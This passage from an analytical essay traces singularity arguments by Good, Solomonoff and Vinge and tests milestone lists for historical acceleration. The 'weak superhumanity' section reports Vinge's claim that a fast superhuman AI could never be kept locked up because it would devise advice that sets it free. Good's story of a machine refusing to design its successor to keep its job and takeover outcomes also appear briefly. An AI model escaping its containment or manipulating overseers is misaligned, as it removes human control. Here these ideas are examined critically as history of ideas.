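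The argument depends heavily on its first premise, and Good admitted that he was speculating. He expected the machine to consist largely of artificial neural circuits that would learn from reward and punishment, much as a child does. The engineer B. V. Bowden had said on television that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since it is easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good replied that if people could build such a machine, they could probably build an ultraintelligent one at double the cost, but he gave no reason for the figure. He also mentioned an estimate that whales have three times as many neurons as people and joked that some of them might be ultraintelligent, which suggests that doubling the number of components does not guarantee ultraintelligence.

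The second premise is hard to dispute, but the third step is weaker than it looks. The definition compares the machine with any one person, but large teams design computers. A machine could outthink any single engineer and still design worse computers than a few thousand engineers working together. Its owners could overcome this by running many copies of the machine, if they could afford them.

"Unquestionably" is too strong for the fourth step. The premises imply that each machine can improve on the last one, but not by how much or how quickly. Suppose the first machine has an ability of 100 and takes a year to design its successor.

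- If each improvement is half as large as the one before, ability goes from 100 to 150, 175 and 187.5, and never exceeds 200.
- If every machine is 50 per cent better than the last and each design still takes a year, ability grows exponentially and doubles about every 20 months, with no end date.
- If every machine is 50 per cent better and also works 50 per cent faster, the design times shrink from 12 months to 8 and then about 5, and infinitely many generations fit into three years.

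All three cases satisfy Good's premises. The first is hardly an explosion, and only the last has a finite-time singularity.

Good took another objection from a science-fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it does not want to lose its job. He replied that the machine could instead improve itself gradually by adding new equipment. His reply addresses the machine's motive, but not the possibility that improvements get harder to find.

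Good valued the machine at a "megakeynes", a million times the worth of the economist John Maynard Keynes, whom somebody had valued at £100 billion. He added that "the sign is uncertain", because the human race might become redundant. In a 1959 report quoted by Muehlhauser (2012), he had written more bluntly that the outcome could be a utopia or "the extermination of the human race", depending on how the machines handled the problem.

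Good's argument does not depend on a law of acceleration. He did not fit a curve to the past, and his reasoning would hold equally well if technology had advanced slowly and steadily for a thousand years before somebody built the machine. Faster progress only brings the date forward. organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good’s* reprints his conclusion, in which he thought it "more probable than not" that people would build the machine within the twentieth century, and that it would transform society "in an unimaginable way". He was wrong about the century and too optimistic about hardware. He was sure that large computers would reach a billion pulses a second by 1980, but processors reached that speed only around 2000.

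### Solomonoff's infinity point

Twenty years later Ray Solomonoff, an American pioneer of the mathematics of machine learning, supplied the speeds that Good had left out. In *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, Solomonoff (1985) listed a series of milestones, including a general theory of problem solving, a machine that can usefully work on improving itself, a machine about as capable as one human scientist, and a set of machines as capable as all computer scientists together. He then asked how fast computing would improve once the last set of machines was running.

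This gets round the trouble with Good's definition, because it compares the machines with the whole profession. Let c be the size of the computer science community, human and artificial, with the human part at the start counting as 1. Let x be the computing power a dollar buys, also 1 at the start. R is yearly spending on the machines, measured so that R = 1 would buy the equivalent of the whole human community in a year at the starting price. Solomonoff's two equations are

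dc/dt = Rx

d(ln x)/dt = Ac

In the first equation, the community grows as fast as money can buy machines. In the second, the percentage growth rate of computing power per dollar is proportional to the number of researchers working on it. Solomonoff set A at 0.173, so that a community of fixed size 1 would double computing power per dollar every four years, the rate he observed in 1985. Combining the two gives

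dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R

Once c is large, the c² term dominates and the equation reduces to the simple hyperbola. For any positive R, the community becomes infinite at a finite date, which Solomonoff called the "infinity point". It comes after about 4.5 years if R is 1, 11 years if R is 0.1 and 21.4 years if R is 0.01. Solomonoff's printed figures are about a tenth of a year higher. Cutting spending to a hundredth therefore makes the wait less than five times as long.

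The second equation has the same form as Kremer's later rule for population and technology. But Solomonoff's inventors are machines, so their number grows when people buy more of them, rather than through births as in Kremer's model. Smaller families, which ended the feedback between population and technology in the population data, would therefore not stop the growth in Solomonoff's model.

Solomonoff put the hardware for one human-equivalent machine at $10 million in 1985, so 10,000 of them, enough to match the profession, would cost $100 billion. Forty years of halving every four years would bring this down to $100 million by 2025. Spending $10 million a year from then on makes R equal to 0.1 and puts the infinity point around 2036. This is the path of the equations with that spending:

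| Years after the start | Size of community | Computing power per dollar | Time for the cost of computing to halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 4 years |
| 5.3 | 2 | 3.6 | 2 years |
| 9.8 | 10 | 87 | 5 months |
| 10.9 | 100 | 8,700 | 15 days |
| 11.0 | infinite | infinite | zero |

Solomonoff did not believe in the last row, because infinities in science, he wrote, usually mean that the equations no longer hold. He identified the falling cost of computing as the critical assumption. The fall had depended on a succession of new technologies, from vacuum tubes to integrated circuits, and for those not yet discovered there was only "a faith based on performance of the past". He still thought a hundredfold growth of the community in those 11 years very likely. That looks optimistic, because by then the cost of computing would have to halve every fortnight, and a chip factory takes years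 to build. Tenfold growth would be much easier for chip factories to support.

The infinity also depends on research staying equally productive. If every tenfold gain in computing power per dollar made each further percentage gain ten times as hard, the same spending would produce only exponential growth. Solomonoff thought productivity might rise instead, because the parts of one large machine can share all their information, whereas human scientists have to talk to one another.

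His cost estimates and milestone dates are even less certain. In an afterthought he conceded that a human-equivalent machine might cost three to ten times as much as he had estimated. He also thought he had overestimated, by at least the same factor, how large a machine would need to be to match the profession, so the two errors might cancel. The general theory of problem solving might take 1 to 50 years, and the dates of the later milestones depended on it.

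In this model, computing improves exponentially until machines start contributing to the research, and then its growth rate begins to rise. Machine intelligence causes the hyperbolic growth here, whereas von Foerster and his colleagues had found hyperbolic growth in two thousand years of population data.

Solomonoff's picture of life near the infinity point owes a good deal to Toffler. He asked readers to imagine everything from relativity and the car to the laser and the digital computer arriving within one year, and he called the result "future shock". But he expected the machines to help. They might explain each new technology in terms people could follow, and he wrote that people would be foolish to use any technology the machines could not explain. He also expected them to predict the results of social action much better than anyone could before. He accepted that this had limits, since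 a forecast can change people's behaviour once they hear it. On the whole, though, he thought the future would become easier to predict, while Vinge thought it would become harder.

### Vinge's column of 1983

Vinge first used the phrase "technological singularity" on a panel in 1982 and put the idea into print in an *Omni* column in January 1983. He calls the column "my first in-print fling at the Singularity" in *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*. Its main passage, reprinted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity*, does not mention acceleration. Vinge begins it by predicting that people will soon create intelligences greater than their own. He says history will then reach a transition, which he compares to the centre of a black hole, and people will no longer be able to understand the world.

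Vinge drew his evidence from his work as a science-fiction writer. He thought writers in the genre could no longer set a believable story more than a century ahead unless a nuclear war held back progress in between. This shows what some novelists found hard to imagine, but it isn't much of a guide to what will happen. It does explain why Vinge cared more about prediction than about growth rates. In a 2001 interview quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction, he said the future would be in some sense unknowable because "the creative impetus would not be from us".

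Others soon made the idea about speed again. The same dictionary quotes a 1989 story by Marc Stiegler in which a character describes Singularity as a time when technology changes so fast that "the effort to keep up with the change will overwhelm us". The character credits this idea to Vinge, but it is the same as future shock.

### The argument of 1993

Vinge (1993) gave the full argument in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, presented at a NASA-sponsored symposium in March of that year. The paper begins with a claim similar to Henry Adams's, that the acceleration of technological progress "has been the central feature of this century". The rest of the argument uses acceleration in several different ways, and in some places doesn't use it at all.

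1. *Technological progress has accelerated throughout the century.* Acceleration sets the scene here, but Vinge derives nothing from it later.
2. *Computer hardware has improved along a steady curve for decades and should match the human brain before long.* Acceleration supplies the date. "Based largely on this trend", Vinge expected greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years.
3. *With good enough hardware, somebody will create an intelligence greater than human.* It might be a computer, a network together with its users, or a person closely linked to a machine. Biologists might also improve the human brain directly, which depends less on hardware. Acceleration provides the equipment. The step also assumes that machines can have minds, and that whoever can equal a human mind can soon surpass it.
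4. *Nobody will prevent this.* Acceleration plays no part. Every advance in automation brings an economic, military or artistic advantage, so a country that bans one "merely assures that someone else will get them first".
5. *Greater minds will make progress much faster, and will create still greater minds in even less time.* Acceleration is now the result of the argument, and its cause is the new minds.
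6. *People will have to discard their old models of the world.* This follows from the distance between the minds, which Vinge compares to the distance between people and animals. The speed of change makes it worse but isn't the reason for it.

The other steps don't depend on the first. If hardware had improved in a straight line, the second step would give a later date, but steps 3 to 6 would not need to change. Vinge made this point most plainly in an interview quoted by Elon University, where he called his vision "very narrow". He said that if people ever make machines as smart as themselves, it is only a small leap to smarter machines, and "that's the end of the human era".

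### Where the date comes from

An exponential curve has no special date, so Vinge could get one from the hardware trend only by choosing a level for it to reach. He chose the computing power of the human brain. The date is the year when the rising trend crosses that fixed level, as in Sandberg's model of machine intelligence overtaking human intelligence.

The computing power needed to match the human brain was very uncertain. Vinge reports that at a 1992 workshop at Thinking Machines Corporation, a supercomputer maker, most participants accepted the roboticist Hans Moravec's estimate that hardware would match the brain in 10 to 40 years. A minority thought the largest computers were already within a factor of 1,000. Others suspected that single neurons do far more computing than most people believed, in which case the machines might be short by a factor of ten billion. If computing power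 doubled every 18 months, it would grow 1,000-fold in 15 years and ten-billion-fold in 50, so hardware could match the brain in 2008 or about 2043. The difference depends entirely on how much computing a neuron does, which can't be determined from the growth of hardware.

The science-fiction writer Charles Platt had pointed out to Vinge that enthusiasts had been saying "within thirty years" for thirty years. Vinge therefore gave specific dates, writing that he would be surprised if the event occurred before 2005 or after 2030, a period that ends in about four years. He also expected the software to be tricky and to need many false starts, so that minds would arrive only after hardware had become substantially more powerful than the brain. On that view, the date when hardware matches the brain is only an early limit for the event.

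### What counts as superhuman

The hardware trend also leads to only one of the two kinds of superhuman intelligence that Vinge describes. "Weak superhumanity" is a human-like mind running very fast. At a million times human speed, it would do a thousand years of thinking in about nine hours. Vinge argued that its owners could never keep it locked up, because it would have ages to think of advice that would incidentally set it free. "Strong superhumanity" is a better kind of mind. Vinge doubted that speed would be enough to produce it, since a dog's mind sped up to live through a thousand years would probably not arrive at any human insight.

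Faster chips could turn a human-level program into the weak kind of superhuman intelligence. But the sixth step's comparison with people and animals concerns the strong kind, and a curve of hardware speed does not show that anyone will achieve it. Vinge could reply that fast minds would have plenty of time to work out how to build better ones. This is plausible, but it is an argument about research, and the researchers would still have to wait for some experiments to run at ordinary speed.

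Vinge creates another difficulty when he discusses "intelligence amplification", the improvement of people with computers and networks. He wrote in 1993 that someone with a PhD and a good workstation could "probably max any written intelligence test in existence". If that counts as greater-than-human intelligence, it had already arrived without causing a break in history. Vinge needs a stricter standard, and the one that fits his argument is the ability to make better minds faster than people can. Good had already included that ability in his definition.

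Popper argued that nobody can know today what people will discover tomorrow. If so, the future is unpredictable in every century, with or without superhuman minds. Vinge therefore has to make the stronger claim that people could not understand what such minds do, even after the fact. A physicist of 1800 could not have predicted the laser but could have learned how one works, whereas no chimpanzee could. If Solomonoff was right that machines could explain their inventions, people could understand much of what the machines did, even if it surprised them, and the break would be less complete than Vinge supposed.

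### "The superhumanity is the essence"

Vinge would not have called ordinary progress a singularity, however fast it became, and he contrasted his view with von Neumann's. After quoting Ulam's sentence, he remarked that von Neumann "even uses the term singularity", which is a little more than Ulam wrote, but appeared to be thinking of "normal progress". Vinge added in brackets, "For me, the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity." Without it, he wrote, there would be "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed", which is a fair description of what Ogburn and Toffler feared.

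Vinge was less careful with his metaphors. He wrote that the Singularity moves closer "as we accelerate through the critical speed", like the shock in a compressible flow. This makes the break depend on speed after all. John Platt had used a similar image in 1965, though he promised calm air behind the shock. Vinge's sentence is missing from *Technological Singularity* (1993), the version printed in *Whole Earth Review* that winter. He may have cut it only for length, but his argument does not need it.

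Vinge also described the break as "an exponential runaway beyond any hope of control". Taken literally, an exponential runaway has no singular point. His account of minds that create better minds "on a still-shorter time scale" suggests faster growth, but not necessarily growth that reaches a singular point at a finite date. If successive generations took a year, then 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 of a year, and so on, each would be shorter than the last, but their total time would grow without limit.

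Vinge probably used "exponential" loosely to mean very fast, and his conclusion does not depend on the shape of the curve. In *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005* (Vinge, 2005), he explained that he had borrowed "singularity" from mathematics for a place where some regularity is lost, "not necessarily a place where anything becomes infinite". He also allowed that the transition might be a soft takeoff, lasting years and with even its beginning and end open to debate, rather than a hard takeoff lasting perhaps less than 100 hours. People living through a soft takeoff might see no sudden break, but they would still end up in a world run by minds greater than theirs.

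### Stent's golden age as the alternative

Stent's prediction that progress would end within decades is compatible with Vinge's, though the two look like direct opposites. Vinge noted that Stent had made an exception for transhuman intelligence. Stent's reasons for expecting an end, such as the fading ambition of people raised in security and the limits of the human brain, would not apply to a machine that had no upbringing and could think better than humans.

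This reply identifies the condition under which Stent's forecast would no longer apply, but does not show that he was wrong about people. Vinge accepted that the condition might not be met. The philosopher John Searle and the physicist Roger Penrose had argued that computers cannot have minds in the way people do, and neurons might be too powerful to match. In either case, Vinge thought, hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s because people would be unable to automate the design work needed for further improvement. There would be some very powerful machines, but nothing would ever "wake up". People would probably see this period as a golden age, and it would also be "an end of progress", much as Stent had predicted.

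In this account of failure, Vinge can no longer simply project the hardware curve, because it rises only as long as machines take over more of the work of designing machines. The trend he uses to set his date therefore already depends on a modest version of what he was trying to predict. An S-curve for hardware would be a sign that the feedback had failed to start.

Vinge returned to the possibility in 2005 with a half-serious law that the effectiveness of software rises only with the logarithm of the hardware's power. Even if hardware doubled in power every two years for decades, software would improve by only the same fixed amount every two years. Large software projects would keep failing, and people would stop wanting faster chips.

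## Is the acceleration in history or in the way it is counted?

Vinge opened his 1993 essay by treating the acceleration of technology as a fact, and most earlier writers also took it for granted. Economists and engineers have measured real acceleration in quantities such as output, energy use and machine performance during part of the last two centuries. Other writers list the great events of the past and point out that the gaps between them shrink, but such lists would probably look much the same even if history had not sped up.

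### Output and energy

World output is the broadest measure. The economic historian Angus Maddison estimated that it grew by about 0.3 per cent a year between 1500 and 1820, 0.9 per cent from then until 1870, and 2.1 per cent until 1913. Growth slipped to 1.8 per cent a year in the period of the two world wars, then reached 4.9 per cent between 1950 and 1973. The growth rate itself rose, so output accelerated in the strong sense, but after 1973 the rate fell to about 3 per cent.

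Energy use followed a similar path. Its growth rate, which had already risen during Adams's lifetime, passed 4 per cent a year in the 1960s and fell back to about 2 per cent by the 1980s. Population growth peaked around the same time. The early figures for output are partly guesswork, but the rise continues through decades with good records. Measuring coal use also doesn't require anyone to judge which items are important enough to count.

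For these totals, then, the acceleration was real, but it lasted only about 150 years.

### Lienhard's fourteen technologies

Machines might still be improving at an accelerating rate when the economy is not accelerating. The engineer John Lienhard tested this in *The Rate of Technological Improvement before and after the 1830s* (1979) by measuring how well particular devices worked, which avoids the trouble with counting inventions.

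He chose technologies that take many inventions to perfect. For each, he picked a quality that engineers had clearly wanted to improve and could express as a number. He excluded size, such as the height of buildings, because he doubted that anyone was trying hard to increase it for its own sake. He stopped measuring a technology when it was complete, as when steam engines reached the limits that physics and materials set on their efficiency. He also stopped when a different kind of technology replaced it, as electrical clocks replaced mechanical ones. He then calculated how much each technology improved in thirty years, which he took to be an engineer's inventive working life.

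| Technology and quality | Period | Improvement in 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanical clocks, accuracy | 1400–1920 | 1.95 times |
| Steam power, efficiency | 1742–1850 | 2.5 times |
| Human flight, height | 1792–1961 | 2.6 times |
| Land transport, speed | 1803–1965 | 1.9 times |
| Drilled wells, depth | 1841–1962 | 2.5 times |
| Refrigeration, coldness | 1860–1936 | 21.5 times |
| Diving vehicles, depth | 1865–1960 | 3.5 times |
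| Electric light, output per watt | 1880–1960 | 6.4 times |
| Air transport, speed | 1884–1967 | 10 times |
| Radio, frequency | 1896–1960 | 18,500 times |
| Liquid-fuelled rockets, height | 1926–1957 | 807 times |
| Particle accelerators, energy | 1930–1960 | 100,000 times |
| Computers, speed of addition | 1945–1970 | 1 trillion times |
| Printed circuits, components | 1959–1976 | 2 billion times |

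Lienhard found that each technology improved at its own constant percentage rate. Land vehicles, from the steam carriage to the jet-powered car, kept nearly doubling in speed every thirty years, even after aircraft had overtaken them. The acceleration came from newer technologies, which improved faster from the start. He estimated that the rates at which new technologies improved stayed roughly constant until 1832. After that, the time a new technology needed to improve by a given factor halved about every 25 years. He concluded that technological progress had become self-reinforcing, and he linked this to the rise of research laboratories and professional engineers.

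If Lienhard is right, no single law of acceleration runs through all of history, because his rates were flat for four centuries. But the table does not show a single change of pace in the 1830s either. Technologies that began between 1841 and 1884 improved by factors of 2.5 to 21.5 in thirty years, and those that began after 1890 improved by a factor of at least 807, so the biggest jump came some sixty years after Lienhard's date. Four of the five newest technologies work with currents, signals or particles instead of heavy moving parts, so a change in what engineers were building may explain much of the jump. Ten technologies are too few to distinguish a continuous rise from two or three steps.

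There is even less evidence for constant rates before 1832. Only four of the technologies began before then. Lienhard dates the height record from 1792 but explains that balloonists soon reached the limit of what people could survive without breathing equipment, so the rate he gives describes the years after 1923. Most of the land transport record also falls after 1832, which leaves clocks and steam engines.

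The newer technologies also had an advantage. In 1979 the electronic computer could be tracked over at most 34 years, and young technologies often improve faster than old ones. (Toffler's comparison of household appliances had much the same fault.) Lienhard answered that a technology's rate of improvement, once established, does not change. Two of his fastest technologies have since slowed down. The collision energy of particle accelerators has risen since 1987 at a rate of only about 32 times every thirty years, instead of 100,000. The fastest computers have improved since 1964 by a factor of about 600,000 every thirty years, instead of a trillion.

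Lienhard's trend for new technologies has done worse. Extended to 1991, when the lithium-ion battery went on sale, it implies about an eightfold improvement each year. The energy these batteries store per kilogram roughly tripled over the next thirty years. Lienhard could reply that chemistry limits batteries, so they fail his condition that only ingenuity should hold a technology back. But if investigators can apply that condition after seeing the results, they can exclude any technology that doesn't fit the trend.

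Even a physical measurement leaves room for choice. Lienhard measured coldness by the inverse of absolute temperature. On that scale, refrigeration improved by a factor of about 1,500 between 1860 and 1932. Measured in degrees below room temperature, it improved by a factor of less than five. Lienhard had good reasons for his choice, since physicists consider his scale more fundamental and it has no upper limit, but someone who wanted to keep food fresh would have preferred to measure degrees below room temperature.

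His trend also has no end date, because the rate of improvement of new technologies rises only exponentially.

### Sagan's calendar and Kurzweil's chart

Milestone lists cover far longer periods than any measurement. The American astronomer Carl Sagan made the best-known one in 1977, when he compressed the history of the universe, then thought to be about 15 billion years long, into a single year. Each day stands for about 41 million years and each second for about 475 years. The big bang falls on 1 January, and farming, cities and everything since fit into the last minute of 31 December.

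The physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis (2002), in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, noticed that the calendar's format had influenced its contents, because Sagan seemed to be reporting what happened in each unit regardless of how events were actually spaced. The dates Modis assigned to the 47 entries support this. Starting about 570 million years ago, fourteen consecutive entries are some 40 million years apart, or one for each calendar day. The last eleven, from the first dynasties of Egypt to the present, are 400 to 500 years apart, or one for each second. Neither run shows any acceleration. The intervals shrink only between the two runs, where Sagan moved from days to smaller units.

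In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), the American inventor Ray Kurzweil plotted such lists on a chart, which Korotayev (2018) describes in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*. The horizontal axis shows how many years ago an event happened, and the vertical axis shows how many years passed before the next one. In the usual version both axes are logarithmic, so the distance from a billion years to 100 million is the same as the distance from 100 years to ten. The points fall close to a straight line, which Kurzweil took as a sign of exponential acceleration.

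Korotayev shows that the line is really a hyperbola. For the version that uses Modis's milestones, he finds that the rate of events per year is close to

2.054/(2029 − t)

where t is the calendar year. This accounts for 99.9 per cent of the variation over ten billion years.

The fit is less impressive than it sounds, because the chart's layout forces much of the slope. Every event on the list has already happened, so the gap between one event and the next can't be longer than the time from the first event to the present. An event 100 years ago can't be followed by a gap of 1,000 years, though one a billion years ago can be followed by a far longer gap. Korotayev's equation implies that each interval takes up about half the time left before 2029. In the actual list, the share varies from a third to three-quarters. If somebody chose the shares at random between a fifth and four-fifths, a hyperbola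 would still account for more than 99 per cent of the variation, because the dates cover so many powers of ten.

### Schmidhuber's series and his doubts about it

Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist known for his work on neural networks, found a pattern that is even neater. Schmidhuber (2006), in *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*, counts back from 2040 in lifetimes of 80 years, halving the distance each time:

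| Lifetimes before 2040 | Date | Some of the events he names |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 39,000 BCE | Modern humans spread from Africa |
| 256 | 18,000 BCE | Bow and arrow |
| 128 | 8200 BCE | Farming |
| 64 | 3100 BCE | Writing |
| 32 | 500 BCE | Greek democracy and science |
| 16 | 760 | Printing in China |
| 8 | 1400 | Mongol empire, guns, Renaissance |
| 4 | 1720 | Enlightenment, steam engines |
| 2 | 1880 | Combustion engines, electricity |
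| 1 | 1960 | Computers, spacecraft, structure of DNA |
| ½ | 2000 | Personal computers, World Wide Web |

Schmidhuber allows each date an error of not much more than 10 per cent of its distance from 2040. This is generous, because windows of that width cover nearly 30 per cent of the timeline on a logarithmic scale and most entries name several events, so at least one will usually fit. Some of the others fall outside the window. The entry for 1400, for example, has a window from 1336 to 1464, but it includes the Mongol empire, which was at its largest in the late thirteenth century, and the Reformation, which began in 1517.

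Jürgen Schmidhuber acknowledged that he might have picked the patterns that suited him, since he was born in 1963, wanted to see the convergence, and could not expect to live long past 2040. *2006: Celebrating 75 Years of AI*, his survey of artificial intelligence, repeats this warning beside the series.

Jürgen Schmidhuber suggested that the apparent acceleration may come from how people remember the past. Individuals, and the history books of whole societies, may give the same amount of memory to longer and longer periods as they go further back. Events from two to four lifetimes ago would then get as much space as events from four to eight lifetimes ago, though the second period is twice as long. Important events would always seem to speed up towards the present, which might explain why people in every age have prophesied an imminent end.

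Schmidhuber illustrated the doubt about acceleration by imagining historians in 1525. They might have noted Western printing in about 1444, the European discovery of America 48 years later, and the Reformation another 24 years after that. If the intervals kept halving, the series would converge in 1540. Schmidhuber (2012) still presented both the series and the doubt, without choosing between them.

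### A list made in 1900

Schmidhuber's memory rule leads to a definite pattern. Suppose that a compiler looks back s years and lists events with a density of k/s per year, where k is a constant. Events 1,000 years back then appear on the list a tenth as densely as events 100 years back. The number of listed events between s₁ and s₂ years ago, where s₂ is the larger, is the integral of the density:

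k ln(s₂/s₁)

This depends only on the ratio of the two distances. One event separates neighbours on the list, so k ln(s₂/s₁) = 1, which gives

s₁ = s₂e^(−1/k)

The time from each event to the present is therefore a fixed fraction of the time from the previous event to the present, and each interval between events is the same fraction of the one before. If k is 1.44, the fraction is one half, as in Schmidhuber's series. The intervals add up to the time between the first event and the present, so the events converge on the day the compiler makes the list.

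The derivation holds even if events occurred at a steady rate, as long as the compiler keeps a smaller share of the older ones. If s is the distance from Korotayev's end date, the density k/s has the same form as his hyperbola. We therefore cannot tell from a good fit to that curve whether events came faster or compilers left out more of the older ones.

The next table applies the halving rule to a compiler in 1900. The examples show how easily one can find something for each date.

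| Years before the list | Date on a list made in 1900 | An event near that date | Date on a list made in 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,120 | 3200 BCE | First writing | 3100 BCE |
| 2,560 | 660 BCE | First coins, in Lydia | 560 BCE |
| 1,280 | 620 | Rise of Islam | 720 |
| 640 | 1260 | Mongol capture of Baghdad | 1360 |
| 320 | 1580 | Drake's voyage around the world | 1680 |
| 160 | 1740 | Cast steel in Sheffield | 1840 |
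| 80 | 1820 | Discovery of electromagnetism | 1920 |
| 40 | 1860 | Darwin's *Origin of Species* | 1960 |
| 20 | 1880 | Electric light | 1980 |
| 10 | 1890 | Electric underground railway in London | 1990 |
| 5 | 1895 | X-rays | 1995 |

A reader applying the rule in 1900 could have concluded that history was about to converge, with milestones due in 1897 and 1898. Applied a century later, the same rule leaves room for only one nineteenth-century event, around 1840. A list that follows it must combine electric light, X-rays and the underground railway with other entries or omit them. Modis's list does roughly this. It has no milestone between the Industrial Revolution, which he dates to 1777, and a single entry at 1900 for modern physics, radio, electricity, cars and aeroplanes.

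The effect has other causes besides forgetting. Erosion destroys old rocks and fossils, few documents survive from early societies, and dates become less precise with age, so separate events merge. Earthquake catalogues list many more events for recent times, mostly because people have kept better records.

The acceleration may still be real. Humans lived without writing for most of their existence, and a fuller record of the Stone Age would not add inventions like the steam engine. A writer can also choose milestones that partly avoid the effect. Hawkins's mindsteps, published in 1983, converge on 2053 rather than on his own time. But a list with shrinking intervals is very weak evidence by itself, because we would expect one whether or not history had accelerated.

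### Modis's two curves

Modis made the most determined attempt to turn milestones into measurements. He grouped 302 dates from thirteen lists into clusters and took the peak of each cluster as one of 28 "canonical" milestones, from the big bang to the internet. He found the clusters using time periods that grow longer in proportion to their distance from the present, chosen so that each would contain one cluster. Almost any large collection of dates sorted this way would produce milestones that get closer together towards the present.

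He next defined the importance of a milestone as the complexity it adds multiplied by the time until the next one. If all the milestones are equally important, then

added complexity = constant/interval

and a milestone followed by a short interval must have added a lot of complexity. With 28 milestones he could calculate 27 values, because the last one had no successor yet.

The rise in the complexity added by each milestone depends on the assumption that all milestones are equally important, which requires the internet to matter as much as the origin of life. If compilers lower their standards for recent events in proportion to the shrinking intervals, every milestone adds the same amount of complexity and the rise disappears. Modis argued that milestones of the greatest importance must be of comparable importance. He also cited Pareto's rule that a fifth of the items account for four-fifths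 of the total, but this undermines his argument, because the largest items in such distributions differ the most, as the fortunes of the world's ten richest people do.

Modis fitted an exponential and a logistic curve to the 27 values, using the number of the milestone instead of the date. His exponential therefore differs from ordinary exponential growth. Each interval is a little under half the one before, so in calendar time the curve is close to a hyperbola and all future milestones arrive within about 26 years. In the logistic version, the rate of change peaked around 1990 and the intervals grow longer again. Modis, in *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity*, a later update, gives the dates that follow:

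| Milestone | Exponential | Logistic |
|---|---|---|
| 29th | 2009 | 2033 |
| 30th | 2015 | 2078 |
| 31st | 2018 | 2146 |
| 32nd | 2020 | 2270 |
| 33rd | 2021 | 2515 |

In 2002 he preferred the logistic curve, giving it a confidence level of 70 per cent against 30 for the exponential. The confidence level is roughly how often random errors would produce a fit at least as bad if the curve were true, not the probability that the curve is correct. Neither figure is low enough to reject its curve. He also objected, on common-sense grounds, that the exponential would soon put milestones only days apart.

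By Modis's own account, the exponential and logistic curves fit the data about equally well except at the most recent point, the 45-year gap between his milestone for DNA, the transistor and nuclear energy (1950) and his milestone for the internet and the human genome (1995). The exponential curve predicted a gap of about 29 years, which would put a milestone around 1979, shortly after the first ready-made personal computers went on sale. If Modis had considered the personal computer important enough to count, he would have had much less reason to prefer the logistic curve, which implies a slowdown, to the exponential, which implies runaway change.

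Whether the forecasts came true depends on the same judgement. In the update, some twenty years after the first study, Modis wrote that none of the five milestones on the exponential schedule had appeared. He suggested that a cluster of achievements in artificial intelligence, robotics and other fields might supply the milestone due in 2033 on the logistic schedule. He then "improved" the data in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Complexity*, keeping only the 14 milestones that concern humans and adding AI as the latest. Modis (2025), in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, ranks AI with the internet and expects the next milestone around 2050 to 2052.

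If one dates the AI milestone to the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, it came about 27 years after the internet milestone. The exponential had predicted 13 years and the logistic 38, so both missed by more than ten years. Modis has also moved the turning point. In 2002 he believed that complexity had grown fastest around 1990 and that its growth was already slowing, but Modis (2026) writes that the rise in novelty "may soon begin slowing".

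### Do separate lists agree?

Defenders reply that people working separately have found the same pattern. Nazaretyan, in *Mega-History and the Twenty-First Century Singularity Puzzle*, cites calculations by Australian, Russian and American researchers that point to a turning point near the middle of this century. Korotayev, who is sympathetic to the idea, shows that this overstates the agreement. The Australian, Graeme Snooks, did not calculate a singularity. Kurzweil, the American, made no formal projection from the milestones, and one of his charts uses Modis's data. The Russian physicist Alexander Panov did calculate a date, but it was 2004 rather than mid-century.

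Korotayev makes a stronger case that the acceleration is real. Modis, in Geneva, and Panov, in Moscow, drew up their lists of major events at almost the same time without knowing of each other. Korotayev checked their references and found no sources in common. Panov relied mostly on Russian scientists and Modis on Western ones. When Korotayev fitted the same type of curve to both lists, Modis's gave an exponent of 1.003 and an end date of 2029, and Panov's gave 1.01 and 2027. Korotayev had been sceptical of such lists and had many objections to the events chosen, but the match persuaded him that they reflected a real regularity. He interprets the end date as around when change begins to slow, not as the start of runaway progress.

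The thirteen lists in Modis's study are far from independent. Only Sagan's list and Modis's own cover the twentieth century, and the choice between his curves depends on the recent dates. Modis assigned the dates in at least three of the other people's lists. Two lists come from the same book, the proceedings of a 1991 symposium in Los Angeles, and Modis wrote that the other twelve had influenced his own. He also welcomed support from a list by Richard Coren, whose logistic curve peaks around 1860, and called the agreement with 1990 "exceptionally good". A difference of 130 years is tiny relative to the age of the universe but too large for a useful forecast of the next few decades.

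Modis's and Panov's lists do seem to draw on independent sources, but both men were looking back from about the year 2000. If the memory explanation is right, that shared viewpoint would produce a similar acceleration in both lists. The memory rule predicts an exponent of 1, which is what Korotayev found, and an end date close to the time of compiling. The fitted dates are some 25 years later than that, probably because careful compilers hesitate to call anything from the last decade or two a milestone.

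The differences between the lists make this explanation more convincing. Korotayev points out that the two lists have little in common between about 400 million and 150,000 years ago, and he takes this as further proof that they are independent. But if history had objective turning points, independent observers should choose many of the same ones. Modis and Panov agreed on the spacing but often disagreed about the events, which suggests that the spacing came from the way people make such lists.

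### A fair test

A fair test would specify what counts as a milestone and who decides before anyone saw the results, and then apply that measure to new data. Otherwise, people could argue in 2033 over whether a milestone had arrived. Unlike most writers on the subject, Modis published dates in advance, but he left himself to judge what qualified.

Researchers could test these explanations now by collecting lists of great events published around 1900 and measuring the intervals near the end of each list. If Korotayev's hyperbola describes real history, milestones around 1900 should be about 60 years apart, and the lists should converge on the 2020s. If the memory rule is right, the last intervals should be 15 years or less, and the lists should converge on the early twentieth century. As a control, compilers who did not know the study's purpose could choose the 27 most important volcanic eruptions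 of the past million years. If those intervals also halved towards the present, the method of listing would be producing the acceleration, since eruptions are not thought to have become more frequent.

For machines, researchers could apply Lienhard's rules in advance. They would choose a large group of new technologies, fix one measure of quality for each, and follow them all for thirty years, including any that turn out badly. Comparing them with older technologies at the same age would remove the advantage that young technologies had in his table.

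## Does a break in history follow from acceleration?

Even if fair tests confirmed the acceleration that milestone lists only suggest, that alone would not imply a break in history. Under exponential growth, change keeps getting faster forever, but no year differs in kind from the year before. An argument for a break needs a further premise, and writers from Adams to Vinge relied on four quite different ones.

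### Claims that come apart

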